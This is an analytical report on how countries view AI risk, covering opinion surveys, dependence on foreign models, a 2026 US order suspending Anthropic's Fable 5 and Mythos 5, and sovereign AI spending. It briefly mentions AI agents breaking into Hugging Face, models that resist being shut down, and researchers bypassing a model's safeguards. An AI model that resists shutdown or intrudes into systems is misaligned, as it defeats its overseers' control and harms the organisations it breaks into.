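The Chinese state can also delay AI products. In 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months until the Cyberspace Administration had finished its rules. But the main concern behind those rules was political content, so the delay doesn't show that the state would hold products back over the risk of losing control of AI.

Some critics doubt that "safety" means the same thing in Beijing. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the Party's political goals remain central and that parts of the Chinese approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The fear of runaway AI can still be sincere, because a ruling party that wants to control everything has an extra reason to dislike AI that nobody controls. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's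 blunt article reflected private thinking inside Xi's government.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects meaningful action only once China treats AI safety as a domestic priority, and compares the present stage to China's climate policy a decade ago. The comparison suggests that pressure from abroad will matter less than a scare at home. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about releasing open-weight models. She also expects, based on how China handled COVID-19, that it would close itself off after such an incident and not share what had happened.

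## What surveys show about hope and fear in different countries

Officials, diplomats and researchers usually speak for their countries on AI risk, but the public may not agree with them. Pollsters who have surveyed people in dozens of countries tend to find hope about AI in China, India and Nigeria and worry in the United States. People in the hopeful countries may still be concerned about the risks.

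That conclusion mixes up four attitudes. People may expect benefits from AI, trust the AI they use, fear near-term harm such as losing a job, or fear a catastrophe. One person can hold all four. For example, a nurse in Nairobi may expect AI to help her patients, trust the app on her phone, worry about her brother's job in a call centre, and think that people could one day lose control of the technology.

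### The surveys and their samples

Much of Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter on public opinion comes from the AI Monitor, a yearly poll by the company Ipsos. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered the most countries. Ipsos (2026) ran a separate poll for Google. The newest of the five is by the British firm Public First, and *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) summarises its results.

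| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Which of China, India, Nigeria, Kenya and Brazil it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Monitor | March–April 2025 | 23,216 people, 30 countries | China, India, Brazil |
| Pew | January–April 2025; United States in March and June | 28,333 people in 24 countries, plus separate American samples | India, Nigeria, Kenya, Brazil |
| Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024–January 2025 | 48,340 people, 47 countries | China, India, Nigeria, Brazil |
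| Google | September–October 2025 | about 21,000 people, 21 countries | India, Nigeria, Brazil |
| Public First | 2026 | over 18,000 people, 15 countries | India, Nigeria, Brazil |

All five surveys include the United States and Germany. Only Pew surveyed people in Kenya, and it did not survey China, so none of the five allows a direct comparison between Kenya and China.

The pollsters also reached different sorts of people. Pew used nationally representative samples and interviewed people face to face in India, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil. The Melbourne team and Google's pollsters worked online, and Google's poll recruited some of its respondents as they browsed the web, a method called river sampling. Stanford HAI warns that the Melbourne team's Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians as a whole.

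In the Melbourne study, which surveyed employees online, more than 80% of respondents in India and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work. Within months, Pew found that only 14% of adults in India and 17% in Nigeria had heard a lot about AI, while about a third in each country had heard nothing about it. Both results may be accurate for the people interviewed, but the online respondents probably have more to gain from AI than most people in their countries.

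### Benefits, trust and everyday worries

In 2025, 59% of the AI Monitor's respondents agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", up from 55% the year before. Excitement about AI was highest in China and Indonesia. In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% across all the countries surveyed. In the United States, 33% expected AI to improve their jobs, below the average of 40%.

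Public First asked whether AI would make society better or worse. Answers were, on balance, most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. They were most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Stuff (2026) reported a survey of young people in ten African and Asian countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and India, in which nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education and learning.

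Respondents in Google's poll put advances through AI ahead of protecting the industries it affects, according to Ipsos (2026). Google has an obvious interest in that result. The result is also weak evidence of attitudes to safety, because someone who would let AI disrupt the taxi business may still want strict tests for models that could help make weapons.

Trust follows a similar pattern to hope, at least among people who use AI at work. In India, China and Nigeria, employees' trust in AI was about as high as their use of it, while in most North American and European countries trust was between 40% and 48%. People were warier outside work, and more than half of all respondents were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

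Age could explain some of the gap, since poorer countries have younger populations and young people tend to like AI more. But Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* shows that people in emerging economies remain more trusting even after adjustment for age and education. The adjustment can't correct for everyone the online survey missed. People in emerging economies are also more likely to think that existing rules and safeguards are adequate. Some of this confidence may be misplaced, because the UN's scientific panel found that most countries cannot assess the most capable new models.

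Nervousness is rising alongside hope. In the AI Monitor, 52% of people said that AI products made them nervous. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 percentage points in a year, while excitement there rose by two points. The survey statement doesn't specify what makes people nervous, so someone who fears scams would give the same answer as someone who fears extinction.

### Hope and worry in the same people

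In the AI Monitor, 59% of people see more benefits than drawbacks in AI and 52% are nervous about it, so at least 11% must be both hopeful and nervous. The overlap is probably much larger.

Pew tested this more directly by asking people how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. They could answer that they were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The last column comes from a separate question about awareness.

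| Country | More excited | More concerned | Equally both | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 50% | 38% | 1% | 5% |
| Germany | 17% | 29% | 53% | 1% | 4% |
| Brazil | 10% | 48% | 37% | 5% | 30% |
| Kenya | 17% | 31% | 43% | 10% | 49% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 24% | 36% | 20% | 32% |
| India | 16% | 19% | 39% | 26% | 35% |

In India, Kenya and Nigeria, the most common answer was that people felt equally excited and concerned. The Economics Observatory puts India and Nigeria among the countries least sceptical of AI, together with South Korea and Israel. Yet the share of Indians who were mainly excited equals the median for all 25 countries. Indians appear relaxed about AI because few said they were mainly concerned, and that share is low partly because a quarter of Indian respondents gave no answer.

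Among the Indians who answered, 78% were at least as concerned as excited. The same calculation gives 75% for Nigeria, 81% for Kenya and 90% for the United States. Indians and Nigerians are less worried than Americans, but many are still concerned.

Some of the "equally concerned and excited" answers may mean very little, because that is a comfortable choice for someone who knows almost nothing about AI. Almost half of Kenyans said they had heard nothing about AI, but only a tenth declined to say how it made them feel. At least 39% of Kenyan adults must therefore have given an opinion on something they knew only from the interviewer's brief description.

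How hopeful or worried a country appears depends heavily on the survey question. Brazil is among the most worried countries in Pew's survey, with a level of worry close to that of the United States, but among the most hopeful in Public First's. Brazilians may well expect AI to improve society and still dislike how fast it is entering their own lives. The two surveys' samples also differ, which may explain some of the gap.

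### Who fears a catastrophe

Few surveys outside the West ask about extinction or loss of control. Public First's poll comes closest to measuring these fears worldwide. Just over a third of its respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Their most common fears included job losses, misuse and loss of human control over advanced AI, and many described AI taking control.

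Seven of the 15 countries in the poll are emerging economies, but Zhang and Johnson don't give figures for this fear in each country, so Germans and Americans could account for most of it. If it is common in Nigeria too, the Nigerian officials who reportedly find existential risk abstract and Western see it differently from many of their own citizens.

The other four surveys ended by October 2025, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so their results may already be out of date. American opinion had changed little in the year before that incident. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% a year earlier and 37% in 2021.

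### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

An early Chinese survey asked directly about catastrophe. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked nine questions of 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two leading universities. They recruited participants on online platforms open only to current students and paid each 3 to 20 yuan (up to $2.80).

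| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.7% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
| Developers worldwide should pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% | 21% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% | 19.0% |

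The students also ranked possible causes of human extinction. AI that does not share human goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the result doesn't show that this lack of concern is specific to China.

The students also ranked AI's own risks by how much each worried them. Surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first-choice votes, almost 27%, and existential risk came second. When Corvino and Li counted the full rankings, misinformation overtook existential risk for second place. These answers are compatible with those to the earlier question, because a student can think that AI is less likely than nuclear war to end humanity and still consider extinction the worst thing AI could do. But a journalist could cite the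 earlier question as evidence that Chinese students dismiss the danger, or this one as evidence that they fear it.

The 60.7% figure is the share of students who disagreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Corvino and Li take this to mean students think safety requires cooperation. Most of those who disagreed probably do think so, but a student who expects AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also have disagreed.

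Americans were more likely than the students to support a pause, but less worried about AI's effects on their lives. In polls from 2023, between 51% and 61% of Americans supported a pause, compared with 35% of the students. In a YouGov poll, 44% of Americans considered extinction by AI at least somewhat likely. About 49% of the students reported little or no worry about AI's effects on their lives, compared with 72% of American adults. This difference in worry may reflect the students' age and education more than their nationality, since students at elite universities probably think about AI more than the average adult does.

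Like their government, Chinese survey respondents seem to prefer regulating AI to pausing its development. Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who warned the UN about extinction, runs a research group that found only 27.4% supported a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. But 90.8% wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for large models used in social services.

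Since the student survey, the AI Monitor and the Melbourne study have measured excitement, nervousness, trust and use in China. Their results support the students' optimism but do not establish how many Chinese people fear extinction from AI. The student survey is still among the best evidence on this, even though it predates DeepSeek-R1 and recent reports of models that resist being shut down.

### Why the answers are hard to compare

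People often agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, and this habit is stronger in some countries than in others. It could inflate the AI Monitor's results in hopeful countries, as well as the students' 80% and 85.3%. It can't explain the 60.7%, because those students disagreed with the statement they were given. Pew's question mostly avoids this problem by having people choose between feelings.

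Political caution may also affect Chinese answers. The student survey was anonymous, but participants gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, and the authorities can monitor WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. Support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches the government's position. Corvino and Li point out that Americans support regulation too, with between 55% and 82% in favour depending on the question, so caution need not be the main reason.

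Translation can change what people think they are judging. Corvino and Li found no natural Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society profoundly, so they used the Chinese phrase for "frontier AI" instead. A student may be excited about frontier AI without having any particular change to society in mind.

Optimism about AI may partly reflect optimism about life in general. The Economics Observatory finds that people in richer countries are consistently more pessimistic about AI. Someone in China or India who has seen incomes rise for decades, often alongside new technology, has good reason to expect the next invention to help too. Their survey answers may therefore reflect that experience more than their view of AI itself.

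Economic growth cannot fully explain why some countries are more hopeful about AI than others. The share of Germans who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 points between 2022 and 2025, while their economy stagnated. Brazilians are poorer than Germans and far more worried in Pew's survey. Pollsters could test the growth explanation by asking the same people about the economy or another new technology and checking whether they are more hopeful about AI.

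### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew asked people how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively, which has some bearing on the argument that AI risk is a problem for the countries that create it. In Nigeria, 79% trusted the United States and 79% trusted China, but only 46% trusted their own country. In Kenya, too, more people trusted the United States (62%) and China (61%) than their own country (54%). In India, 89% trusted their own country, 64% the United States and 27% China. In Brazil, only 36% trusted their own country, and about the same share trusted the United States and China.

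Wording also affects survey results on trust in regulation. Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, and trust was lower in five other countries. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in that comparison.

The Nigerian and Kenyan answers fit the view that the countries with the labs should deal with the danger. They may also show little more than goodwill, since Poushter and colleagues found that people who like a country tend to trust it on AI. Trusting the United States to write good rules is also different from thinking that it should pay for safety in Nigeria. If India's government wanted its own safety rules, it would start with the confidence of nearly nine in ten adults, while Nigeria's would first have to persuade a public that has more faith in foreign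 regulators.

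## Economic benefit and dependence on foreign AI

Nigerians' trust in foreign regulators carries little risk while people are just trying out AI on their phones. The risk grows once a hospital, tax office or power company depends on a model that someone abroad can switch off.

### What counts as dependence

Reliance on foreign AI counts as dependence only if the supplier or its government can withdraw, reprice or alter it and no substitute is ready. Dependence becomes a national problem when losing the AI would interrupt critical services, leaving people without medical care, pay or electricity.

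Ordinary trade usually fails at least one of these tests. A bakery in Mombasa that uses imported wheat relies on foreigners every day, but if one exporter stops selling, the importer can find another. A student who polishes essays with an American chatbot could lose access without warning and be only slightly worse off. A hospital does depend on foreign AI if it uses one foreign company's model to sort emergency patients, has never tested another, and no longer employs the nurses who used to do the sorting.

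Companies that lose access to an AI model may not be able to start using a substitute right away. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for companies that lost a model in June 2026, lists what they should check before switching to another. The list includes their own policies, promises to customers, limits on data handling, validation procedures and industry rules. For a bank, these checks could take months, even if connecting the new model takes an afternoon.

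A supplier can also withdraw AI faster than most traded goods. If a tractor maker stops exporting, farmers keep their tractors and have trouble only when they need spare parts. A closed model runs on the company's servers, so customers lose the model itself when the company cuts them off. How soon a cut-off harms a country depends on what that country was importing.

| Bought or taken from abroad | What the supplier or its government can do | When users feel it | Possible substitute |
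|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Switch them off, raise the price or change what they refuse | At once | Another company's model, or an open-weight one |
| Cloud computing | Close accounts or limit what customers may run | Within hours or days | Another cloud, after moving the data |
| Chips | Stop selling new ones | Over years, as machines age and demand grows | Few, because so few companies make them |
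| Standards | Change the tests that models must pass | Slowly, often without noticing | National tests, if there are people to write them |

A country can remove one of these forms of dependence and still have the others. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that a ministry has downloaded, but the ministry may still run it on a rented American cloud. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, likewise argues that hosting data centres in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off of American services.

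### Dependency theory

Economists argued about dependence long before AI. In 1949 Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist at the UN's commission for Latin America, described a world economy with an industrial centre and a periphery that sold it raw materials. He argued that the prices of raw materials tended to fall relative to those of manufactured goods, so the periphery had to export more coffee or copper to buy the same machine. He wanted Latin America to build its own industry. Andre Gunder Frank went further in *The Development of Underdevelopment* (1966), claiming that poor countries were poor because of their ties to rich countries, not simply because they had started late, and that they had developed most when those ties were weakest.

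Some of this fits AI well. Congo exports tantalum and India loses trained researchers, while most of the revenue from frontier models goes to a few American companies. Nigerian officials who fear that value will flow to San Francisco are describing a centre and a periphery. *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, a commentary in Modern Diplomacy by the Indonesian consultant Tuhu Nugraha, warns of "permanent dependency" for countries that have no early access to the most capable models and no part in deciding which risks are acceptable.

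Prebisch's argument about prices fits AI less well. The price of AI at a given level of ability has fallen sharply since 2022, so a country that exports coffee can buy more of it each year. Developers also give some models away, unlike the makers of locomotives. But the low prices may not last. The French council points out that AI companies have heavily subsidised access to their best models, and it expects this to change as OpenAI and Anthropic go public.

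Frank's theory does not easily explain South Korea and Taiwan, which grew rich by trading with the centre and now supply it with memory and other chips. It also explains little about France or Australia, which are rich countries that depend on American models. Both men were mainly concerned with a gradual loss of income, whereas a foreign government can cut off access to a closed model within hours.

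### The case for accepting dependence

According to Financial Express, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* warns that concentration leaves developing countries "potentially dependent on technologies they do not control". The report still advises them to use foreign AI and not to pursue complete AI sovereignty. To limit this dependence, it says, governments should buy models, cloud services and digital tools from several providers, so that they can switch without rebuilding their systems.

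The main reason is cost. A government that wants its own frontier model has to pay for chips, researchers and electricity, and then pay again when the next generation of models arrives. A company in Accra that adapts an existing model to Ghanaian law needs some local data and a few engineers.

In November 2026 the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argued that governments with high debts have little room for expensive AI industrial policies and often measure the full budgetary effects of such policies poorly. A tax break for a data centre or a promise of cheap electricity, for example, can cost a treasury money for years without appearing as spending. The think tank recommends improving governance and creating conditions in which businesses can use AI productively.

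These are good arguments against building a frontier model in Nairobi, but they are much weaker against cheaper forms of protection, such as a backup contract or an open-weight model on a ministry's own machines. Using several providers, as the World Bank advises, is also a form of protection, and a government has to decide how much to spend on it.

### How large the gains might be

That decision depends on how much a country gains from AI, and economists disagree widely. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. A year later Daron Acemoglu of MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, put the ten-year gain in American productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital) at no more than about 0.7%. The tenfold gap is too large to be explained by the difference in what the two figures measure. Acemoglu expected companies to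 find AI profitable for only a small share of tasks within a decade. Both estimates came before AI agents could do long pieces of work by themselves, so they may be too low.

Poor countries may gain less from AI than rich ones. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries, which have fewer industries that AI can help and are less prepared to use it.

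None of these figures measures how much more a country gains from a foreign supplier's best model than it would from an open-weight model or last year's version. The French council doubts that the most advanced models yield significant productivity gains at this stage. If it is right, a clinic that uses AI to summarise patients' notes could lose access to the newest model with little effect, though a team defending a power grid against hackers might be affected immediately.

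### The cut-off of June 2026

In 2026, access to the newest models mattered most in cybersecurity. In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, lets organisations use the model to fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. On 2 June Anthropic said it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

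Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, all named in press reports. Ten are rich allies or partners of the United States in Europe, North America or the Pacific, and the other four are Switzerland, Japan, South Korea and India. The EU's cybersecurity agency was also about to join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Glenbrook's list is incomplete, but India is the only developing country on it, so most of the Global South had no access to lose. It may still have benefited indirectly, since many of the organisations maintain software that other countries use.

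On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of trusted defenders. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

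*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes this as a blow to allies that had gained access to Mythos less than two weeks earlier. That is a fair description of the politics, but it conflates two models. The partners had been promised Mythos Preview, while the order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said that its other models would not be affected. Partners who already had the Preview should therefore have been able to keep using it.

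OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6. DW reports that the company was asked to release it only to vetted partners. Winter-Levy writes both that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" OpenAI and that it barred a public release, so it is unclear how much choice the company had. The government later lifted these restrictions too.

Americans were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use it again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic on the risks had "yielded significant progress". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, after a 19-day absence.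 Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on 30 June that it was still working with the government on access for its other American and foreign Mythos partners. A day later it announced that it had restored access to both models, but did not say whether every foreign partner was included.

Fable 5 also came back slightly changed. Amazon researchers had prompted the order by finding a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A software company in Bangalore, which had no part in the negotiations, therefore got back a model that refused more of its work.

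The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, said that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Neither side blamed a foreign customer, so a country could follow every rule and still lose access because of a dispute between two American companies and their government.

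### Whether using a model is an export

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

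According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the order also covered civilians in other countries, such as a nurse in France. The department also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

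The main legal question is whether someone who uses a model receives an export. A person in Lyon can send a question and get an answer without the model's weights ever leaving the company's servers. The Harvard essay compares this to cloud computing, which the department has treated as a service outside these rules. In 2016 the department also wrote that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

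The government could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this. The Harvard essay finds the reply weak because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

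Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the legal basis plausible but noted that export controls had not traditionally covered the remote use of American software. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not go that far. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

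A court victory would help foreign users only as long as Congress did not change the law. Foreign users also have little support in the process. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments. The State Department, which is responsible for relations with France and Japan, therefore had no veto over a decision that cut off both countries. Kessler added that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with it before releasing a model.

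### How Europe reacted

European officials objected to being treated as a security risk. *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models* (Newman, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity and called for cooperation. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the cut-off another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty.

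The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* describes a split among European researchers over whether to build competing models or bargain for access. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute wants contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade. The threats matter because a contract with Anthropic would not have stopped the Commerce Department.

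The French council sees the cut-off as part of a longer series. Adobe moved to suspend its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council thinks a long or large-scale cut-off of ordinary office software or cloud hosting is unlikely, but sees the June order as a step towards making such measures normal.

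It also linked the cut-off to warnings about catastrophic risk, arguing that large technology companies promote these warnings so that only a few of them can hold the most advanced AI and collect the revenue. The June order is poor evidence for this, since it took Anthropic's newest product off the market against the company's wishes. The order is better evidence for suspicion of governments, because Washington cited a danger to everyone and then restored access for American organisations first. European officials who remember that may be slower to believe the next warning, even if it is true.

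The episode shows that the United States can cut off its allies, but it is much weaker evidence of how much harm a cut-off would do. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short for many hospitals or banks to build anything critical on it, and Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, kept running. The customers most at risk were probably those whose software switched to the newest model automatically.

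American interests also limit how long a cut-off is likely to last. Rozenshtein notes that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could weaken confidence in the country's AI industry. Customers who are cut off have a reason to find other suppliers, so the dependence is partly mutual. This protects a large market such as the EU more than a small one such as Rwanda, which brings American companies little business.

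### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country gains *b* = $1,000 million a year from foreign AI, compared with doing without it. Each year there is a *p* = 5% chance of losing access, which would cost the country *L* = $4,000 million in closed clinics, late payments and hurried repairs.

The expected loss is *p* × *L*, or $200 million a year. The gain is $1 billion a year, so the country is on average $800 million a year better off if it accepts the dependence. The country would break even if *p* were *b* ÷ *L* = 25%, or one cut-off every four years on average.

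Now suppose the country pays *c* = $50 million a year for a second supplier, including tests and staff who know how to switch. If the second supplier keeps working, a cut-off costs only *M* = $1,000 million. But the same foreign order might stop both suppliers, and *q* is the chance that it does. The expected yearly loss becomes

*p* × [*q* × *L* + (1 − *q*) × *M*].

| Choice | Yearly gain | Cost of backup | Average loss in a cut-off | Expected yearly loss | Net yearly gain |
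|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One supplier | 1,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Two suppliers, *q* = 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 900 |
| Two suppliers, *q* = 80% | 1,000 | 50 | 3,400 | 170 | 780 |

*All amounts are in millions of invented dollars.*

Adding a second supplier raises the net gain to $900 million if an order against the first would never affect the second. If the same order would probably stop both, the country does worse than with one supplier because it pays for a backup that rarely helps. With these numbers, the backup is worth its price only if *q* is below two thirds.

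The US government restricted Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month, so a country that buys from both may have a high *q*. That country would do better to pair an American model with one from another country, or with an open-weight model on its own machines. Using several providers, as the World Bank advises, protects a country much better if the providers answer to different governments.

### What the sum leaves out

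Nobody knows *p*, because one order in June 2026 is too little to estimate a yearly chance from, and the chance probably differs between quiet years and crises. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen warns that a cut-off during a diplomatic conflict could seriously damage the European economy if it had come to rely on strong AI. A country cut off in such a conflict might also face sanctions or cyberattacks at the same time, which would make *L* larger too.

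Averages are also a poor guide for a country that could not recover from the loss. At 5% a year, the chance of at least one cut-off in ten years is about 40%. If the invented country had a $20 billion economy, a $4 billion loss would equal a fifth of its annual output, and its finance minister might reasonably give up some of the average gain to avoid that loss.

A supplier's government can also benefit from a country's dependence without cutting off its access. It could hint that access is at risk and ask for a vote at the UN or the end of a tax on American technology companies. If the country gives in, no cut-off takes place and *p* appears low, but this calculation leaves out what the country gave up in its foreign policy.

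*L* grows over time as staff lose the skills to work without AI. In the first year after a tax office adopts AI, it still has staff who can check returns by hand, so a cut-off means some overtime. Ten years later those people may have retired without trained replacements. The yearly gain probably grows too, but a government that compared the two when it signed the contract would have used a value of *L* that is now much too small. It can slow the growth of *L* by having staff do the work without AI for a few days each year.

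## How countries try to reduce dependence, and what it costs

A tax office can get through a cut-off if its staff stay in practice, but many governments want more protection, and most of them call their goal AI sovereignty. Hardly any country could build and run all the AI it relies on without foreign permission, so asking which parts a country controls is more useful than asking whether it is sovereign. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, use the term "partial sovereignty" because real AI systems mix domestic and foreign parts.

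### Five degrees of sovereignty

| What the country controls | What this protects against | What foreigners can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Its data and applications | Losing records, or having to rebuild a service in order to change models | Models, cloud computing, chips |
| Open-weight models on its own machines | A supplier switching off, repricing or altering the model in use | Newer models, chips, technical help |
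| Its own data centres | A foreign cloud company closing accounts | Chips, spare parts, software |
| The training of its own models | An end to foreign releases, or neglect of local languages | Chips for the next training run |
| Chip production | An end to chip sales | Chipmaking machines, materials, designs |

A country doesn't have to go through these in order. It can train a model on rented foreign machines, or pay for a data centre that a foreign company runs. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), includes a "sovereign" cloud in Abu Dhabi budgeted at $3.54 billion. The government's data stays in the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates the cloud on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, so a US government order to Oracle could still affect the cloud.

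The cheaper degrees of independence protect against the fastest cut-offs, such as a foreign company closing its service. A chip embargo does its damage slowly, but protecting against one costs far more.

### What the higher degrees would cost Europe

In *Digital Sovereignty*, an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Nicklas Lundblad estimates that Europe would need at least €500 billion ($582 billion) to match what American companies can do now in cloud computing and AI. He then adds chips, other software, online services, higher pay for engineers and lost growth, which brings the total to about €3.6 trillion. GZERO Media reported the cloud and AI figure as a cost over ten years.

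Lundblad calls this a back-of-napkin calculation and says costs could vary by 40% in either direction. Nearly half of the total is growth he thinks Europe would lose while its companies used inferior tools, rather than spending. He previously led public policy work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in European customers, and he recommends spending €300 billion on partnerships instead. But his figure for cloud and AI may well be too low. Five American companies could invest more than that in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), though they are building for customers worldwide.

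The European Commission estimated in a draft that strengthening the EU's autonomy in cloud, AI and semiconductors would cost €320 billion over ten years (Agence Europe, *€320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU's autonomy*). Estimates for the separate parts add up to more. The Belfer Center at Harvard estimates that at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity would cost about €300 billion by 2036. The National's *Making our own choices* (2026) gives €120 billion for doubling the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The estimates probably cover different things, and a 20% share of the chip market might not include the advanced chips that AI requires.

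### How many governments are trying

GZERO Media also reported, citing the think tank CNAS, that state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments started 51 projects in the second half of 2025, the most in any half-year so far, and 41 in the first half of 2026.

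By these numbers, there were about 143 projects at the end of 2025 and at least 51 a year earlier, so the total grew less than threefold during 2025. The fivefold figure must start from an earlier date or measure something else.

Most of these efforts are small. Two fifths of the countries back only one project, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of all disclosed investment. That total includes both money already spent and plans that governments have only announced. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects, which is why CNAS says that building data centres to escape American clouds "only shifts exposure" to another American product. The shift can still be worth paying for, because it gives a country more time to respond to a cut-off.

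### India's national models

CNAS counts 11 state-backed projects in India, more than in any other country. India is also one of the few places with programmes already running for compute, models and data. The market research firm Sacra, in *$100B sovereign AI boom*, puts the cost of the government's IndiaAI Mission at $1.1 billion. The mission supports Sarvam AI, whose model for Indian languages has 105 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 27 times as many.

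A model's size only roughly indicates its ability, but CNAS finds that all the state-backed models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. The Indian government still runs its digital platforms on Amazon's cloud. So far India has gained models that a foreign company cannot withdraw, but it still depends on foreign chips and data centres.

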